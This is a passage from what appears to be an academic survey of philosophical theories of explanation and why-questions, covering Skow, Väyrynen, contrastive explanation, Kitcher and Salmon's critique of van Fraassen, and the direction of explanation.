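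- **Answers do not depend on a person.** A complete answer should then specify whatever the event depends on. Jane's failure depends on the arithmetic as well as on the numbers of children and strawberries.

Skow's list of his own writings includes no reply to Lawler, but Kappes defends Skow. Against the first argument, Kappes points out that a true and complete answer to "Who made that sound?" may satisfy only people who already know certain things about the person named, but this doesn't make those things part of the answer. Hintikka's account supports Kappes here, since it allows that a direct answer need not be conclusive for everyone who hears it.

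Kappes objects to the second argument by asking how an event could depend on a law, in the sense that matters for explanation, without the law being a first-level reason. Lawler has granted that the law is not a first-level reason, so she needs a kind of dependence other than causation or grounding, and she does not describe one.

Kappes seems right on both points, but Lawler's criticism of the charge against Hempel still holds. Hempel said that an explanans must include a law, which does not commit him to calling the law a reason why the event happened. Her objection does not affect Skow's theory of *reasons*, but his theory of *answers* now depends on a premise that he treats as common ground and his opponents can reject. He also has to say that "It landed at 4.4 metres per second because it fell one metre and s = √(2dg)" is strictly false, although it sounds fine.

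### The snowy sidewalk

Väyrynen argues that the theory omits something that matters in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his objection with the question of why I ought to shovel the snow from my neighbour's sidewalk. Suppose the reason is that I promised to. If "ought" implies "can", the promise gives me a duty only if I can shovel. My ability is an *enabler*, a condition that allows another fact to be a reason.

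My ability to do something doesn't seem to be a first-level reason why I have a duty to do it. If it were, all my duties would have this reason in common. I can also do many terrible things, and my ability to do them doesn't count at all towards a duty to do them.

Väyrynen gives three arguments against the obvious reply that my ability is a second-level reason, meaning a reason why the promise is a reason.

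- A better candidate for a second-level reason is that promises create legitimate expectations. That fact helps to *make* the promise a reason, whereas my ability is only a necessary background condition.
- Causation and grounding run in one direction only, but two facts can enable each other. Väyrynen borrows an example about the footballers Bale and Ronaldo, each of whom is a good forward partly thanks to the other.
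- Someone who knows that I ought to shovel can infer that I am able to, without knowing any reason why I ought to. It would be odd if that person already knew a second-level reason.

The argument about direction is less damaging than it looks. According to Väyrynen, Skow had already allowed in 2016 that some reasons why are enablers and are neither causes nor grounds. If such exceptions occur only at the second level, Skow can still say that every reason why an *event* happened is a cause or a ground. The other two arguments do not depend on that concession.

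Väyrynen also considers treating my ability as a presupposition of the question "Why is my promise a reason why I ought to shovel?" He thinks this may work here but not in general. On some views, for example, an experience is good because it is pleasant, provided the pleasure is not vicious. He sees no sign that the question "Why is its pleasantness a reason why it is good?" presupposes this condition.

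By Belnap and Steel's definition, though, the question arguably does presuppose that the pleasure is not vicious. If a vicious pleasure is no reason at all, the question has a true direct answer only if the pleasure is not vicious. So this way out looks more promising than Väyrynen allows. Skow would still need a principled way to distinguish enablers that are presuppositions from those that are second-level reasons, such as the oxygen, and he has not offered one.

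The objection mainly counts against extending Skow's theory to questions about duty, which he did not design it to answer. The theory can remain unchanged for events such as the lighting of a match.

### Are causes and grounds enough?

Kappes accepts the distinction between levels but doubts that causes and grounds are the only first-level reasons. McHugh (2024), in *On the Nature of Reasons*, questions instead whether every cause is a reason. Samara goes to a bakery for a croissant, finds none and orders a muffin. There are no croissants because the baker is ill, but Samara doesn't know that. McHugh finds it natural to say that the baker's illness *caused* her to order a muffin, but less natural to say that it was the *reason* she did. The second claim sounds much better if someone has told her about the illness.

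McHugh concludes that R is a reason why P if "P because R" is true, with an optional further condition that the relevant person believes it. "She called because her mother was ill" can be doubtful in the same way, for example if her mother was too ill to come to lunch and she called only to ask where her mother was.

Skow can reply to the bakery example because, according to Väyrynen, he holds that "reason why" and "because" are ambiguous, and that only one of their meanings reports a person's own reasons for acting. On this view, the baker's illness is a reason why Samara ordered a muffin, but not one of *her* reasons for ordering it. McHugh's optional condition and Skow's ambiguity predict much the same judgments about the example, so it gives Skow little reason to revise his theory.

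## Does every why-question ask for a contrast?

On Skow's theory, we answer a why-question about an event by citing its causes or grounds. Van Fraassen thinks the event alone doesn't settle what we should cite, so he puts a contrast class into every why-question. Alan Garfinkel defended a similar view in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), with the bank robber Willie Sutton as his example. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly.

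On this *contrast view*, "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?", and the question is indefinite until its wording or the context supplies Q. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* points out that Hempel and Bromberger had assumed "Why P?" asks about P alone. On this *plain view*, Sutton truthfully answered the priest's question but left out the part the priest cared about.

### Adam and the apple

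The best evidence for the contrast view is that stressing a different word in a why-question can change what counts as a good answer. Soare (2021), in *Why is 'Why' Unique?*, traces the argument to Fred Dretske's 1972 work. Soare also sets out Bromberger's version, which compares "Why did Adam eat the apple?" with "When did Adam eat the apple?"

| Stressed word | A suitable answer to "why" | A suitable answer to "when" |
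|---|---|---|
| Adam | He was the one Eve worked on | At 4 pm on 15 August |
| apple | It was the only food around | At 4 pm on 15 August |
| eat | He could think of nothing else to do with it | At 4 pm on 15 August |
| none | God intended it to happen | At 4 pm on 15 August |

Stress also changes what the speaker implies. "Why did ADAM eat the apple?" suggests that someone else could have eaten it but didn't, whereas "When did ADAM eat the apple?" suggests that someone else did.

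A defender of the plain view has to explain why stress affects answers to "why" and not to "when". One possible explanation is that Adam ate the apple at a single time but for many reasons. Eve's persuasion, his hunger and the lack of other food may all have contributed, and the speaker usually wants to hear only some of them. The speaker might then stress a word to indicate which reasons to mention, without changing the question.

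### Contrasts with "not"

Paul Humphreys argued that we can ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it burned green rather than, say, red. A contrast theorist will probably reply that the foils are all the other colours. If the asker insists that they have no other colour in mind, the theorist can still say that the asker wants to know why the copper burned green rather than not burning green.

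David-Hillel Ruben considers "rather than not" redundant, and van Fraassen's own truth conditions support him. If the contrast class contains just P and ¬P, an answer with the core A is true exactly when

P ∧ ¬¬P ∧ A

is true. This is equivalent to P ∧ A, which is also the truth condition when there are no foils at all. So if contrasts with "not" count, every why-question has a contrast, but this tells us very little. The claim is only interesting if every why-question has a more specific foil, and the question about the copper suggests that some do not.

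*Breaking the explanatory circle* offers two reasons for the contrast view that do not depend on how people use the word "why". One is the slogan that explanations cite difference-makers, and a difference requires at least two things. But P and ¬P are already two things, so the slogan doesn't require a more specific foil.

The other reason is that explanation ought to be transitive, meaning that if A explains B and B explains C, then A explains C. Without contrasts, this principle has counterexamples. Suppose a dog bites a man's right hand, so he rings a doorbell with his left. The bite explains why he rang with his left hand, and his ringing with that hand explains why the bell sounded, but the bite does not explain why the bell sounded.

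Adding foils shows where the chain from the bite to the bell breaks. The bite explains why the man rang with his left hand *rather than his right*, but the bell sounded because he rang with his left hand *rather than not ringing*. The foils don't match, so we can't join the two explanations. A defender of the plain view can also solve the problem, by saying that the bell sounded because the man rang it, whichever hand he used, and that it was a mistake to say his using his left hand explained the sound.

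### The reduction of Temple and Ruben

Many why-questions do state a specific foil. Temple and Ruben argue that we can restate these questions without a contrast:

"Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P ∧ ¬Q?"

On this proposal, "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than the pear?" means "Why did Adam eat the apple and not eat the pear?" The foil only adds a clause to the topic, so a theory of why-questions doesn't need a contrast class.

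Risjord's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, concerns a man called Art who is a vegan and is allergic to chocolate. Art eats fruit for dessert. Consider two questions about him:

- Why did Art eat fruit, rather than eating ice cream and skipping the fruit?
- Why did Art eat fruit, rather than eating chocolate and skipping the fruit?

The correct answer to "Why did Art eat fruit rather than ice cream?" is that he is a vegan, and the correct answer to "Why did Art eat fruit rather than chocolate?" is that he is allergic to chocolate. (This assumes that the ice cream contains milk and the chocolate doesn't.) Let P be "Art ate fruit", and let the foils Q₁ and Q₂ be "Art ate ice cream" and "Art ate chocolate".

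1. According to the reduction, the questions ask why P ∧ ¬Q₁ and why P ∧ ¬Q₂.
2. Both foils say that Art skipped the fruit, so P entails ¬Q₁ and also entails ¬Q₂.
3. When P entails ¬Q₁, adding ¬Q₁ to P adds no information, so P ∧ ¬Q₁ is logically equivalent to P. The same goes for P ∧ ¬Q₂.
4. The two conjunctions are therefore equivalent to each other, and the reduction turns both questions into "Why did Art eat fruit?"
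5. But the original questions have different correct answers, so they are different questions.

Without the words "and skipping the fruit", Art could have eaten both fruit and ice cream, so P would not entail that the foil is false.

The argument also assumes that if two topics are logically equivalent, asking why one holds is the same as asking why the other does. Temple and Ruben could deny this by distinguishing equivalent propositions, as van Fraassen was inclined to do with sodium's structure and spectrum. They could then say that we explain P ∧ ¬Q₁ by explaining P and ¬Q₁ separately. Art's being a vegan explains why he didn't have ice cream, and his allergy is irrelevant to that.

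This reply saves the reduction from Risjord's argument but makes contrastive questions too hard to answer. Peter Lipton imagines that he saw the play *Jumpers* when he could have seen *Candide*. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. But it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If we had to explain both halves of "He saw *Jumpers* and did not see *Candide*", his taste would not be enough. Similarly, Art's veganism does not explain why he had fruit instead of no dessert.

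John Carroll replies that Lipton's taste does explain why he saw *Jumpers*. This reply is hard to accept in general. Suppose a café has only stale apple cake and stale pear cake left, and Art orders the apple cake because he prefers apples. His preference explains why he did not order the pear cake, but we would still wonder why he ordered stale cake.

Christopher Hitchcock has a better way to do without contrastive topics. He proposes that to explain why P rather than Q is to explain P while taking for granted that either P or Q is true. Given that Lipton was going to see one of the two plays, his taste is enough to explain why he saw *Jumpers*. Given that Art was going to have either fruit or ice cream without fruit, his being a vegan is enough to explain why he had fruit. We then have only P to explain, as the plain view requires. But the foil now affects how much a complete answer must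 contain, which is an important concession to the contrast view.

### Which foils make sense?

In 1986 Elliott Sober gave an example of a contrastive question that nobody could answer: "Why is Kodály a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian?" According to Temple and Ruben's reduction, we could easily answer it by explaining why the composer Zoltán Kodály was a Hungarian and, separately, why he was not a vegetarian. Van Fraassen's definition also allows the question, provided that Kodály ate meat and some relevant proposition is true. Several philosophers have therefore proposed limits on which foils can go with which topics.

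Sober proposes that "Why P rather than Q?" presupposes a *common cause*. The truth of P and the falsity of Q must trace back to the same cause, and that cause must make P more likely than Q. Sober thinks the question about Kodály meets neither requirement, presumably because his nationality and his diet had separate origins.

Sober's presuppositions may not explain why it sounds strange to ask why Kodály was a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian. Suppose he grew up in a Hungarian family that ate meat every day, and that this upbringing made him both a Hungarian and a meat-eater. The upbringing would then be a common cause, and it would make him far more likely to be a Hungarian than a vegetarian. Sober's presuppositions would be true, but the question would sound just as strange.

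Lipton proposes a *difference condition* for causal answers. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P and point out that the history of ¬Q contains no corresponding event. For example, John rather than Bill has paresis because John had syphilis and Bill did not. The condition works well here because it is clear what would correspond to John's syphilis.

It is less clear what would correspond to a cause of Kodály's nationality. If having vegetarian parents corresponds to having Hungarian parents, "because his parents were Hungarians and not vegetarians" satisfies the difference condition. Lipton can reply that a contrastive question is sensible only if the fact and the negated foil have similar causal histories, so that the differences stand out. The histories of a nationality and a diet are not very similar. But then the difference condition alone does not exclude the question,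 and we have to judge how much similarity is enough.

Eric Barnes (1994) accepts Lipton's point about similar histories and adds a stricter requirement. We must be able to see the fact and the foil as possible outcomes of *a single type of natural causal process*. This requirement handles the Kodály case most clearly. People acquire a nationality by a process that can make them Hungarians or Austrians, and a diet by one that can make them vegetarians or meat-eaters, but no familiar process makes people either Hungarians or vegetarians.

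Barnes's proposal also suggests a way to make the question reasonable. At a banquet where the organisers seat each guest at either the Hungarian table or the vegetarian table, a waiter looking at the seating plan might well ask why Kodály is a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian. The waiter uses the words in a special sense, but the question makes sense because a single process, the seating of guests, now has these two outcomes.

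However, the requirement is too strict for why-questions in general. "Why is the plural of *cheval* *chevaux* rather than *chevals*?" is a good question, and Bromberger's answer, that the word ends in *-al*, does not describe a causal process. Lipton's and Sober's conditions are also about causes. All three are more plausible as limits on requests for causes than as part of the meaning of "why". Van Fraassen could include any of them in the relevance relation when the asker wants a cause, without restricting contrast classes themselves.

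### Does the sentence or the context supply the foil?

In reply to van Fraassen's argument about Adam, Bromberger said that a speaker who stresses a different word utters a different sentence, so "Why did ADAM eat the apple?" and "Why did Adam eat the APPLE?" are two sentences with the same spelling. If we wrote down stress, as we write down word order, we would rely less on context to tell which question someone is asking.

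Stress narrows the contrast in a why-question but does not fully determine it, as Cox shows with a pair of cases. Suppose Adam could have eaten either the apple or an orange, and someone asks why he ate the APPLE. "Because he doesn't like oranges" is a possible answer. If the alternative was a pear, that reply doesn't answer the question, even though the asker stresses the same word. Stress limits the foils to other things Adam could have eaten, and context determines which ones.

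Many linguists share Bromberger's view that "why" has a special syntax. Soare gives an Italian example in which *perché* ("why") occurs with a stressed, contrasting phrase, as in "Why should we have told him THIS, not something else?" The same construction is ungrammatical with *che cosa* ("what"), as in the equivalent of "What have they said TO GIANNI, not to Piero?" The linguist Luigi Rizzi concludes that *perché* starts out at the front of the clause, whereas *che cosa* moves there and leaves a gap. If "why" always has the stressed phrase in its scope, this could explain why stress affects the answers to why-questions.

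Cox disagrees, and the case for a gap is the subject of *Bromberger on the Syntax of Why-Interrogatives*. "Why did Eve say that Adam ate the apple?" can ask for Eve's reason for speaking or for Adam's reason for eating. If "why" leaves a gap, we can explain the ambiguity by saying that the gap may be in either clause:

- Why did Eve say [that Adam ate the apple] ___?
- Why did Eve say [that Adam ate the apple ___]?

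"Where did Eve say that Adam ate the apple?" is ambiguous in the same way. Soare discusses a similar example, "Why did you ask her to resign?" Soare and Ur Shlonsky argue that "why" does move, but from a position near the front of its clause. So "why" may leave a gap and still have a special place in the sentence.

Cox's account of meaning matters more to the dispute about contrast. Suppose Eve offers Adam an apple, a pear and an orange. "Which fruit did Adam eat?" then has three possible answers, because the context limits "which fruit" to the fruits on offer. Cox suggests that a contrast limits the range of reasons in much the same way.

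He builds on an example from David Lewis. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University in Melbourne invited him. He also went because he likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, but that would also have been a cause of a visit to Oxford. Lewis concludes that someone who asks the contrastive question wants a cause of the actual visit that would not also have been a cause of the alternatives.

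Lipton found a problem with Lewis's rule. If Oxford had invited Lewis too, the invitation from Monash would not explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. By the rule, it would still be a good answer, because it would not have been among the causes of a visit to Oxford. Cox repairs the rule by excluding any cause if a *relevantly similar* event would have been among the causes of the alternative. Oxford's invitation is relevantly similar to Monash's, so Monash's is excluded.

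On Cox's theory, a reason is always a reason for P, and the contrast only determines which of these reasons the asker wants. Van Fraassen needs a relation among the core of the answer, the topic and the contrast class. Cox's version is simpler and makes "why" less exceptional. But "relevantly similar" is as vague as Lipton's "corresponding", so Cox also has trouble saying when two histories match.

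Lipton's example of his taste in plays is also awkward for Cox. On Cox's account, that taste can be a reason why Lipton saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* only if it is a reason why he saw *Jumpers*. Cox can reasonably reply that a reason need not be a complete explanation.

### Experiments on contrast

Psychologists have tested whether changing the context or the contrast changes the explanations people give. Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010), in *Background shifts affect explanatory style*, asked people to explain a sequence of events. Changing the background changed how often participants explained the events by a mechanism and how often by a purpose.

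This fits van Fraassen's general view that explanations depend on context. But a switch from mechanisms to purposes seems to change the kind of reason people give, which he would represent with the relevance relation rather than the contrast class. The new background may also have changed what participants believed about the events. They could then have given different explanations even if they understood the question the same way.

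In another experiment, reported in *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, people explained why an object floats in a liquid. Some considered a single case, and others also had a contrasting situation. The researchers sorted the explanations into three types, and some apparently fell under more than one.

| Type of explanation | No contrasting situation | Contrasting situation |
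|---|---|---|
| Properties of the object or liquid, such as density | 46.1% | 18.5% |
| Relation between object and liquid | 32.9% | 19.2% |
| Contrast | 35.5% | 64.4% |

The analysis covered 222 responses, and all three changes were statistically significant. *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings* notes that some participants used a contrast even though nobody had given them one. The contrast view predicts this, but most participants in that condition did not mention a contrast. They may have had one in mind without saying so, and the percentages don't show whether they did.

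A contrast in the situation does not always have this effect. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports an experiment in which participants knew of two contrasting cases but answered a question that did not mention the difference between them. There was no contrast effect. The researchers suspect that the question's wording matters. For example, if a stone breaks a piece of glass but not a steel plate, and we ask why the glass broke rather than the plate, people should say that glass is more brittle. The researchers did not test this, but it would explain why knowing about an alternative is not always enough to make it a foil.

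When the asker does not state a foil, listeners have to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how they do this with 200 participants and 15 short stories. In one set of stories, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. About a quarter of the participants chose which of three questions the asker meant:

- Why did Sally instead of Frank open the window?
- Why did Sally open the window instead of not opening it?
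- Why did Sally open the window instead of turning on the air conditioning?

The other participants judged the alternatives without seeing the why-question. One group said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another said which alternative was closest to what happened, and a third said what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg then compared each group's choices with the foils picked by the participants who had seen the why-question.

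| Judgement about the alternative | Correlation with choice of foil | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| It could have happened instead | 0.82 | 67% |
| It is closest to what happened | 0.62 | 37% |
| It could happen next | 0.58 | 33% |

People apparently choose the foil by thinking about what could have happened instead, given what they now know. In one version of the story, only Frank wants cooler air, it is hotter outside than inside, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Before Sally acts, it isn't obvious who will do what. Once she has opened the window, we can infer that she wanted to cool the room, perhaps as a favour to Frank, and we wonder why she didn't use the air conditioning.

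We can learn a good deal about conversation from these results, but they do not show that every why-question has a foil. All three options were contrastive, so participants could not say that the asker wanted to know why Sally opened the window, without any contrast. The closest option was "instead of not opening it", which on Ruben's view means the same as asking without a contrast. Participants also read the questions rather than hearing them, so the experiment could not test the effect of spoken stress.

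The finding fits both views of why-questions. A contrast theorist will say that listeners work out which question the speaker has asked, much as they work out whom "she" refers to. On the plain view, listeners already know the question and work out which part of the answer would help. The floating experiment doesn't show which view is right either, because people might mention a contrast in order to answer the question at all or only to answer it more helpfully.

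One could separate meaning from helpfulness by asking people to judge reports of knowledge. Suppose Eve knows that Adam ate the apple because he was hungry, but has no idea why he chose it over the pear. People would then judge whether "Eve knows why Adam ate the APPLE" is true. Nobody in the story has asked Eve for anything, so whether her information would be helpful is irrelevant. If most people called this report false but accepted "Eve knows why Adam ATE the apple", that would be good evidence that the contrast affects what the words "why Adam ate the apple" mean. Van Fraassen and Cox both expect this result, so it would not decide between them.

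## What makes an answer relevant?

Fixing the topic and the foils of a why-question does not settle which truths answer it. Suppose someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear. Eve offered him the apple, and the Nile floods in summer. Both statements are true, but only the first seems to answer the question. Bromberger tried to pick out the right statement by its logical relation to laws and to the topic, and Skow holds that it must cite a cause or a ground. Van Fraassen leaves the choice to the relevance relation R, which the context supplies along with the topic P and the contrast class X. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that because he puts no limits on R, his account lets almost anything explain almost anything.

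### Kitcher and Salmon's argument

Salmon reprinted the paper in his collection *Causality and Explanation*. The argument needs only van Fraassen's definition of a direct answer.

1. Let P and A be any two true propositions, and let X be any set that contains P and whose other members are all false.
2. Let R be the relation that A bears to ⟨P, X⟩ and that nothing else bears to anything.
3. The triple ⟨P, X, R⟩ is then a why-question. Its topic is true, its foils are false, and a true proposition bears R to ⟨P, X⟩, so all its presuppositions are true.
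4. "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A" is therefore a true direct answer.
5. No other proposition bears R to ⟨P, X⟩, so there is no other direct answer.

By this recipe, "because the Nile floods in summer" is the only answer to one question about why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear. Banning relations that hold in only one case would not help, because R could match ordinary causal relevance for every other topic, as long as the Nile's flooding is the only truth that bears R to Adam's choice.

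Kitcher and Salmon conclude that for any two truths there is a *context* in which one is the only explanation of the other. The five steps don't quite establish this, because they show that the triple exists but not that anyone could mean R when asking why. Still, van Fraassen says context selects R, and his definitions don't restrict which relation it may select.

### A perfect score for a bad answer

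Van Fraassen also has three tests of an answer: how probable it is, how far it favours the topic over the foils, and how it compares with its rivals. Kitcher and Salmon call an answer *perfect* if it does as well as possible on all three, and they show how to build a perfect answer around any truth A. Let Z be the disjunction of the foils, and let the core of the answer be

B = A ∧ (A → P) ∧ ¬Z

This time a proposition bears R to ⟨P, X⟩ whenever it entails P. Suppose the accepted background K contains A, P and the negation of every foil.

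- **Probability.** K contains P and so entails A → P. K therefore entails B, which makes B certain.
- **Favouring.** B entails by itself that the topic is true and the foils are false, whichever part of K we use to assess it.
- **Rivals.** No rival can be more probable than B or favour the topic more. If a rival screens B off, B screens off the rival in turn, and van Fraassen does not count that against an answer.

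In the example, B is "The Nile floods in summer; if the Nile floods in summer, Adam ate the apple; and Adam did not eat the pear."

The construction has a small gap when the topic and the foils cover every possibility, because ¬Z then entails P and A is not needed to derive it. Moving ¬Z inside the conditional, to give A ∧ (A → (P ∧ ¬Z)), fixes this.

Hempel and Oppenheim faced the same trick in the argument that explained the snow on Everest by the conductivity of metals. They excluded it by requiring a way to verify the particular premise without verifying the explanandum. Van Fraassen could adopt a similar condition, but it would be a formal limit on R, and the 1961 counterexample shows that such limits are hard to get right.

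In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), an extract from *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen thinks his account of what a why-question is has already solved the traditional problems of explanation, and he says he does not mean the three tests to solve them. This weakens the objection to the tests, but it means that R alone must exclude irrelevant answers.

### The stars and the date of Kennedy's death

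Kitcher and Salmon also give a less artificial example. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, and the foils are his dying on other days of that year. R is astral influence, which relates the positions of the stars and planets at a person's birth to their fate. The core A is a true description of the sky when Kennedy was born.

This question arises by van Fraassen's definition, because the accepted background implies that Kennedy died on that day and on no other, and does not rule out that some true proposition bears R to the topic. A is such a proposition, and astronomers accept it. Kitcher and Salmon think we should reject the question instead of answering it, because astral influence is not a kind of relevance.

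A does well on the test of probability, since it is part of accepted science. How well it does on favouring depends on what the probabilities measure. The positions of the planets in 1917 made no difference to the objective chance that Kennedy would die on one day rather than another. But if the probabilities are the degrees of belief of an asker who trusts astrology, learning A may well raise the probability that he died on 22 November. Requiring the answer to draw on accepted science would not rule A out, because A meets that requirement and the astrology affects only the asker's probabilities.

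Kitcher and Salmon therefore want to add the presupposition that R is a genuine relevance relation. They do not think we can define genuine relevance as the power to shift probabilities among the members of X, because artificial answers like B have that power too.

Kitcher and Salmon leave open whether the genuine relevance relations are the same for all sciences at all times. Physicists stopped explaining motion by purposes after the scientific revolution. One could say that purposes used to be relevant in physics and ceased to be, or that they never were and physicists found this out. On either view, someone has to separate the genuine relations from the contrived ones. Kitcher and Salmon report that van Fraassen agreed with this in conversation and thought Aristotle's four types of cause were a promising start.

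### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen's main evidence that context can reverse the direction of explanation is a short story. The narrator is having tea on a terrace with an elderly French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower approaches, and he asks why it must be so long. The Chevalier replies that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. The tower's height, the sun's course and the laws of light then determine the shadow's length.

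That night a housemaid, who afterwards leaves through the wall, gives the narrator a different account. The tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved. He vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, and "that is why the tower had to be so high".

If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the height h of the tower and the length l of its shadow are related by

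h = l tan θ

When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, for example, a 175-foot tower casts a shadow about 303 feet long. We can calculate either length from the other, as with the pole and the wire. The Chevalier explains the shadow by the tower's height, as is usual, but in the maid's version the shadow seems to explain the height.

Kitcher and Salmon accept the maid's explanation of why the tower is so high, but they deny that the shadow explains its height.

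1. The Chevalier wanted the shadow to reach the terrace.
2. He knew the relevant facts about the sun and light.
3. He concluded that a tower of a certain height on that spot would cast such a shadow.
4. He built a tower of that height, and towers do not change height by themselves.

The maid's explanation starts from a desire the Chevalier had before there was any tower or shadow. It would be just as good if a neighbour had put up a taller building on the day the workmen finished, so that the tower's shadow never fell on the terrace. This objection seems decisive. For a real reversal, van Fraassen would need a context in which the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower through the laws of optics, without appeal to anyone's plans.

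Van Fraassen's definitions do allow the length of a tower's shadow to explain the tower's height. Suppose the foils are that the tower has various other heights, and that A bears R to the topic when A and the background facts K(Q) yield a D-N argument for the height that uses no psychology. K(Q) contains the position of the sun and the laws of light, which it must also contain for the height to explain the shadow. The length of the shadow is then the core of a perfect answer to why the tower is that high.

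Kitcher and Salmon can turn other failed D-N explanations into perfect answers in the same way, such as the explanation that Horace is bald because he belongs to the Greenbury school board and all its members are bald. They conclude that van Fraassen's theory presupposes a solution to the problem of direction without supplying one.

Van Fraassen also faces a dilemma. If he leaves the relevance relation R unrestricted, any answer can count as relevant. If he admits only objective relevance relations, two theories could fit the same observations while only one of them answered genuine why-questions. Explanatory power would then be an objective merit of a theory beyond its empirical adequacy, which he set out to deny. Kitcher and Salmon call this only the first step of an argument for realism, because van Fraassen could still accept that a theory explains without believing that it is true.

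### Can accepted science restrict R?

Outside his formal definitions, van Fraassen requires an explanatory factor to be scientifically relevant. Lloyd and Anderson, who credit the point to Alan Richardson, say that Kitcher and Salmon quote this requirement but apply it only to the evaluation of answers. If we also apply it to questions, we reject the question about Kennedy because no accepted theory recognises astral influence. It then makes no sense to ask how well its answers would score. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

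On this reading, people with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence should not reject the question. That will trouble anyone who thinks the stars were never relevant to anybody's death. Lloyd and Anderson reply that we can find out which relations are objective only through our theories. Salmon had hoped to secure objectivity with Peter Railton's *ideal explanatory text*, an account of everything relevant to an event, of which actual explanations convey only parts. Lloyd and Anderson answer that adding such a text would not change which requests scientists accept, what explanations they give or how they judge them.

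This defence works well against the examples of the stars and the Nile, but less well against the tower. Optics connects the tower's height with the length of its shadow, and the equation can be used to calculate either from the other. If a connection by an accepted law is enough for scientific relevance, the shadow's length is relevant to the tower's height.

Scientists also accept that a tower blocks light and that its shadow does not affect the tower. If we count this as part of accepted science, the shadow is no longer relevant, because a causal claim excludes it. A constructive empiricist can use causal claims from accepted theories without believing them. But then those theories determine the direction of explanation, and the asker's interests cannot reverse it.

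### Constraints on inference

Kitcher tried to solve the problem of direction without starting from causes. *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry* (Khalifa, Millson and Risjord 2018) describes his theory that explanations use the patterns of argument that best unify what we accept, meaning the fewest and strictest patterns that let us derive the most conclusions. We already derive the dimensions of objects from their origins and later history. Deriving dimensions from shadows would require an extra pattern but give us no new conclusions, so the shadow does not explain the tower's height.

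Eric Barnes found a case that this theory gets wrong. In a closed system of particles that obey Newton's laws, we can calculate later states from earlier ones and earlier states from later ones. Both calculations belong to the same unified theory, but later states do not explain earlier ones.

Khalifa and colleagues propose a different test. They treat explanations as inferences that further information can defeat, and they require an explanatory inference to be *sturdy*, meaning that it succeeds where its competitors fail. The test is to suppose that the competitors' premises are false and see whether the inference still holds.

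They apply the test to Bromberger's example of the Empire State Building, which is 1,454 feet high and casts a shadow of 839.5 feet when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon. We can infer the height from the shadow and the angle, or from the fact that the architects planned a building of 1,454 feet. If the architects had planned a different height, the building and its shadow would both have been different, so the inference from the shadow would have had a false premise and a false conclusion. That inference is therefore not sturdy, and the shadow does not explain the height.

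Someone might object that the builders could have departed from the new plan and reached 1,454 feet by mistake. Khalifa and colleagues reply that if mistakes did affect the height, an inference from what the builders did defeats the inference from the shadow. If no such mistakes occurred, we should hold that fact fixed during the test.

It is less clear that the inference from the architects' plan passes. Suppose the shadow were not 839.5 feet long and the sun were still 60 degrees up. By the laws of optics, the building would not be 1,454 feet high, whatever the architects had planned. For the inference to pass, we have to imagine that something else changed the shadow, such as another building in the way. We naturally imagine this, but probably because we already think heights affect shadows and not the other way round.

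Khalifa and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with billiard balls of equal mass. Ball C hits ball A, which moves off at 1 metre per second and hits ball B. Afterwards A moves at 0.6 and B at 0.8 metres per second, in line with the conservation of energy:

1² = 0.6² + 0.8²

We can therefore infer A's speed before it hit B from the later speeds, or from how C moved. To test the inference from the later speeds, we suppose that C moved differently. If we hold nothing else fixed, the inference still works, because C could still have sent A off at 1 metre per second, for instance by hitting it at another angle. If we rule out every other way of inferring A's speed, the two inferences defeat each other.

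Khalifa and colleagues get the right result by using James Woodward's definition of an actual cause to decide what to hold fixed. They maintain that inference is still more basic than causation, because causes matter here only by making some inferences sturdy. But the test gives the right answer only after we know what caused what, so causation seems to determine the direction of explanation in this case.

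Those who put inference first have a better example. At any moment, there are two opposite points on the equator with the same temperature. Let D(x) be the temperature at x minus the temperature at the opposite point x′, so that D(x′) = −D(x). Unless D(x) is zero, D is positive at one of these points and negative at the other. Temperature varies continuously along the equator, so D must be zero somewhere in between. The continuity of temperature explains why such a pair exists, but not the other way around.

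This explanation has a direction, but the continuity does not cause the match. If the weather at the two matching points had been different, another pair would have matched. Skow's theory covers only concrete events, so it does not apply directly. Extending it to include grounds looks unpromising, because on a common view the fact that there is a matching pair is grounded in the particular pair that matches, and citing that pair would not tell us why there had to be one.

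### Constraints from causes

Elsewhere in *Causality and Explanation*, Salmon argues that physical processes give explanations of particular events their direction. Hempel was willing to explain why a light beam from A passes through a point C partly by its later arrival at B. Salmon replies that, according to the wave theory, light from A crosses the boundary between the two media over a wide region around C, and interference cancels the waves that do not pass through C. This explains the path without mentioning anything that happens later.

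If later events could explain earlier ones, the traces an event leaves would explain the event. Geologists explain the unusually high level of the metal iridium in a layer of clay about 65 million years old by the impact of an asteroid or comet, and nobody explains the impact by the clay. The widths of tree rings are good evidence of a drought in fourteenth-century Arizona but do not explain it. In Hempel's terms, citing the clay or the tree rings answers a reason-seeking question about the impact or the drought.

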